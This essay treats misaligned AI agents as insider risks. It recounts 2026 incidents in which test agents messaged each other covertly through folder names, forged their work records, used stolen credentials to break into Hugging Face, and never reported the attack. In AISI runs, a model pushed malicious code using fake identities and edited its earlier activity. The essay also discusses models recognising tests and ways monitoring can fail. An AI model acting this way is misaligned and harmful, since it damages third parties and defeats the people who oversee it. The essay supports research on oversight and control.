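An AI agent that reads a company's email, edits its code and holds its passwords could do much of the damage a trusted engineer could, but the company's vetting usually covers only the engineer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations doing high-stakes work should treat such agents as possible insider threats too. The memorandum was written jointly by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It concerns models used by the US government and its contractors.

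### Access, harmful action and rules written for people

The US government's definition of an insider threat covers anyone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Pistillo and colleagues reduce this to two elements: authorised access and actions that can do damage. Neither requires malice, so the argument that an AI model can be an insider threat doesn't depend on whether it can intend anything.

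AI models now run on the American military's classified networks. The military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

Most of the evidence that AI models take harmful actions comes from research. In experiments, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy their own weights to another computer. Some have secretly gained extra permissions or lied about what they had done, which would make an insider harder to catch. Models also make ordinary mistakes, which could expose secrets on a classified network.

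Pistillo and colleagues concede that models which behave this way in adversarial tests won't necessarily do so in deployment. This caveat matters most for blackmail, the best-known example. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's account of testing 16 models, some of which resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. Anthropic's scenarios were artificial and left the model no other way to pursue its goal. The tests show that models can blackmail people, but not how often an agent in an ordinary office would try it.

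Pistillo and colleagues write that "most, but not all" of the government's insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes based on those policies may not cover AI agents. Where a policy depends on access instead, an agency could apply it to AI agents now.

They want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously so that harmful actions can be reported and blocked, and add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and monitoring. Agencies should also define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and have procedures for containing it, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. Much of this adapts continuous vetting and the adjudicative guidelines for clearance holders to software.

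### Are the two risks really the same?

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That is right about the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaks it. It doesn't follow that the same checks would find the leaker. (Their conclusion goes further and says that the models themselves have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which nothing in the memorandum supports.)

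Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examined the comparison between AI agents and human staff. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and started from a Google DeepMind safety argument. It is based on the assumption that if human staff can't do serious harm under normal oversight, an AI agent can't either unless it is as good at stealth as the best humans. Barrett and colleagues classed the similarity between human and AI stealth as an "unvalidated assumption". An agent may act faster than its overseers can respond, produce more work than they can read and get far more opportunities to do harm than an employee. It may also use strategies that no human would think of, or try every option until one works.

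The two risks can also combine. Barrett and colleagues compared their case with NPSA's guidance on human insiders and noticed that it had left out staff who use the agent to do harm, agents that influence staff, and outsiders who manipulate the agent. Separate programmes for people and software could each miss an engineer who gets an agent to open files he isn't allowed to open himself.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the human analogy "precise". It argues that the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, and that a misaligned agent is like them. It also says that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in every test and differently afterwards,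 a definition that leaves open whether any such agent exists.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

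OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave each other messages in the names of folders they created in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

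The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they wrote in their reasoning that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead they went to Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and they reached private database records and code.

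Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering, and the other agent dropped the plan. Between three and six agents considered telling a human about the cheating or hacking, but none did.

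These findings have limits. OpenAI decided which dates METR could cover, though they agreed on the questions together. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, but METR says the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and expects some errors remain.

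### Ten runs out of 122

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It was one of two testing organisations to report such incidents that day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The most serious came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

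| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Ten in 122 is about 8%, but this is not the rate at which deployed agents attack people. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. The runs also weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused the accounts and instructions it left online. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

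The rate of unsanctioned actions affects what share of alarms are correct. Monitoring software might catch 90% of the runs in which an agent does something unsanctioned and raise a false alarm on 1% of the rest. At AISI's rate, it would correctly flag nine of the ten bad runs and wrongly flag about one of the other 112, so about 89% of its flags would be correct. If one run in 10,000 were bad, about 0.9% would be correct, as with the equally accurate test of operators in the section on the polygraph.

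A false alarm does less harm to an AI agent than to a person. An employee who fails a polygraph may spend years under suspicion, whereas a paused agent loses no pay or reputation and its owner loses some time. An organisation can therefore tolerate many more false alarms about agents, but somebody still has to review them. At the lower rate, a million runs would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

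### Testing a model before it starts work

An employer can give an applicant a psychological test once or twice, but a developer can put a model through the same scenario thousands of times. If the model behaves properly in 30,000 independent runs, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs under those conditions. Even if all 122 of AISI's runs had been independent and free of misbehavior, they would have ruled out only rates above about 2.4% with the same confidence.

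The qualification "under those conditions" matters because a model may recognise a test. When asked whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, frontier models perform well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Models sometimes mention unprompted that they may be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9% of transcripts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found far fewer such remarks in its own tests but treats its count as a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without writing so.

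It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. They also found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

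*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, has evidence for both views. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But suspecting a test had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model wrote that the right answer in a simulated test might be to refuse, but then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid and did so.

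A pilot at a medical has reason to appear healthier than he is. A model that recognises a test may likewise behave better than usual, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may also behave worse, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A tester therefore can't correct for this by assuming that the model is somewhat worse in real use than in the test. AISI could not establish how far its agents thought the people they targeted were fictional. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

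### Self-report and colleagues' reports

An AI agent's written reasoning is in one respect more candid than a medical form, on which pilots choose what to disclose, because agents often record what they are doing and why. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules and made little effort to hide it there, although they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, the developer has the same problem as the aviation authorities, since penalising a model for what it admits might only teach it to stop admitting it.

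An agent's reasoning also doesn't always reveal its misconduct. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for certifying AI agents before they make market decisions, describes an experiment in which agents colluded more without any noticeable change in how suspicious their reasoning looked.

Peer reporting failed completely at Hugging Face, but the agents, unlike nuclear plant workers, had no training in behavioural observation, no legal duty to report and no named manager to tell. The few agents that considered raising the alarm wrote that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some treated the message board as the proper authority. None looked for a way to reach a human. The case shows that agents don't reliably report each other on their own initiative, but not what they would do with clear instructions and a working channel. OpenAI could find out by rerunning the test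 with both, in a sealed copy of the same environment.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes agents whose only reward comes from detecting and reporting collusion among others. That avoids relying on agents to interrupt other work to report collusion, though rewarding reports could produce many bad ones.

Researchers disagree about how far an agent should go in reporting wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that whistleblowing by artificial agents needs protection and should perhaps be compulsory, while Pistillo and colleagues list covert whistleblowing among the misaligned actions that could leak secrets. An agent can misread an email as evidence of fraud, and a report to a newspaper can't be undone. Letting the agent report to someone inside the organisation who is independent of its user would capture much of the benefit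 at far less risk, but would help little if the whole organisation were complicit.

### Deterrence, suspension and recertification

Employees follow rules partly because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison. The Hugging Face agents faced neither penalty. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the other agents. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote that its chance of passing was perhaps already near zero and that the sacrifice was rational.

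They did respond to the prospect of a check. Because they expected a scorer to read their records, they spent days learning to fake them, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contain forged entries. The forgeries METR found were small trials. In the *Position* experiment, telling agents that someone would monitor them reduced collusion only slightly. Agents implicitly prompted to collude did so considerably more when told that their thoughts would be monitored. One experiment on price-setting isn't conclusive, but a warning can't be relied on to restrain an agent.

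Suspension works much better on software than on people. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The hard part is deciding when to let the agents resume. On 5 July, after a flood of agent activity had crashed the package store, OpenAI began a security investigation and paused several tests. It replaced the store, which wiped an earlier message board, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon the agents were exchanging messages again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had removed the messages and worked on one security hole, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared store they could write to.

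People in reliability programmes return to duty only after someone has reviewed why they were removed. The Decoder reports that METR has called for an equivalent review of AI models, in which independent investigators would examine whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Its own work at OpenAI covered neither question, so it can't say whether the company's models are ready to return to use.

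Agents need more frequent certification than human operators because an agent can change overnight. Barrett and colleagues define a configuration as the combination of the model version, the permissions and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and memory. A change to any of these should trigger new tests, since a new tool or a longer memory may give the agent abilities it lacked when it was assessed. Automated tests can be repeated this often, unlike interviews with warhead technicians. But a model that recognises a first test may also recognise a repeat. *A Calibrated Instrument*, a paper on detecting changes in a model's behaviour, calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

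Some changes would not trigger a new certificate. When the agents found the message board, their version, scaffold and official permissions stayed the same, but their behaviour changed within hours because of what they read. Only monitoring them while they worked could have detected the change.

### Why copies of one model fail together

If ten of a company's 10,000 employees are spies, a colleague chosen at random to watch one of them is almost certainly loyal. But if the company runs 10,000 copies of one AI model, the copies all share the same weights, so a situation that makes one go wrong is likely to make the others go wrong too. The base rate is therefore more the share of situations in which the model goes wrong than the share of agents that are bad.

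Pairing an AI agent with a copy that reacts the same way undermines the two-person rule. Suppose an agent would go along with a harmful plan in one situation in 1,000. If a second agent had the same failure rate but judged independently, both would go along in only one situation in a million. If the second agent is a copy that always reacts as the first does, both would go along in one in 1,000, and the second adds no protection.

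Real copies fall between these extremes, because chance and different instructions make them diverge. The Hugging Face case looks closer to the worse extreme. About 95% of the agents were copies of one OpenAI research model, and of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined the attack. That figure overstates the effect of shared weights, since the agents also read each other's messages, and one cited its peers' participation as a reason for continuing. Giving the same choice to copies that can't communicate would separate the effect of shared weights from that of the messages.

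Pairing different models should help. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs, while the five least troublesome models never did. But there were few runs and several were connected, so they are weak evidence about any one model. Different models may still share faults, particularly if they come from the same developer. Most of the remaining Hugging Face agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

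METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts as well, although an investigation of a human conspiracy would not use a reviewer so closely related to a suspect. METR found that the model often sided with the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with an innocent description. METR found no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out.

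One advantage of AI agents being copies of the same model is that a developer can correct a fault in all of them at once, whereas pilots with depression have to be treated individually.

### The case against the comparison

Sceptics can object that calling an agent an insider implies human motives such as resentment, greed or divided loyalty, none of which is needed to explain the 2026 incidents. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. On this view, an employer should worry less about an agent's loyalty than about the tasks it gives the agent.

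The wrong picture could also lead a programme modelled on human vetting to waste money profiling a model's character while agents work on impossible tasks with an open internet connection. Ordinary engineering failures contributed to both incidents. OpenAI's package store didn't separate its users, someone had left Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. AISI plans to tighten network controls, monitor tests live and check that each task is solvable, and none of these measures depends on a theory of insider behaviour.

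The objection is strong against psychological tools but much weaker against the rest of the comparison. NPSA's guidance names capability, opportunity and motivation as the conditions for harmful behaviour. Barrett and colleagues avoid having to assess motivation by assuming that the agent is misaligned and asking what would stop it. Access limits, independent review and a proper decision about return to service all work under that assumption. Better task design does not remove the need for these controls, because in some of AISI's runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still targeted real people.
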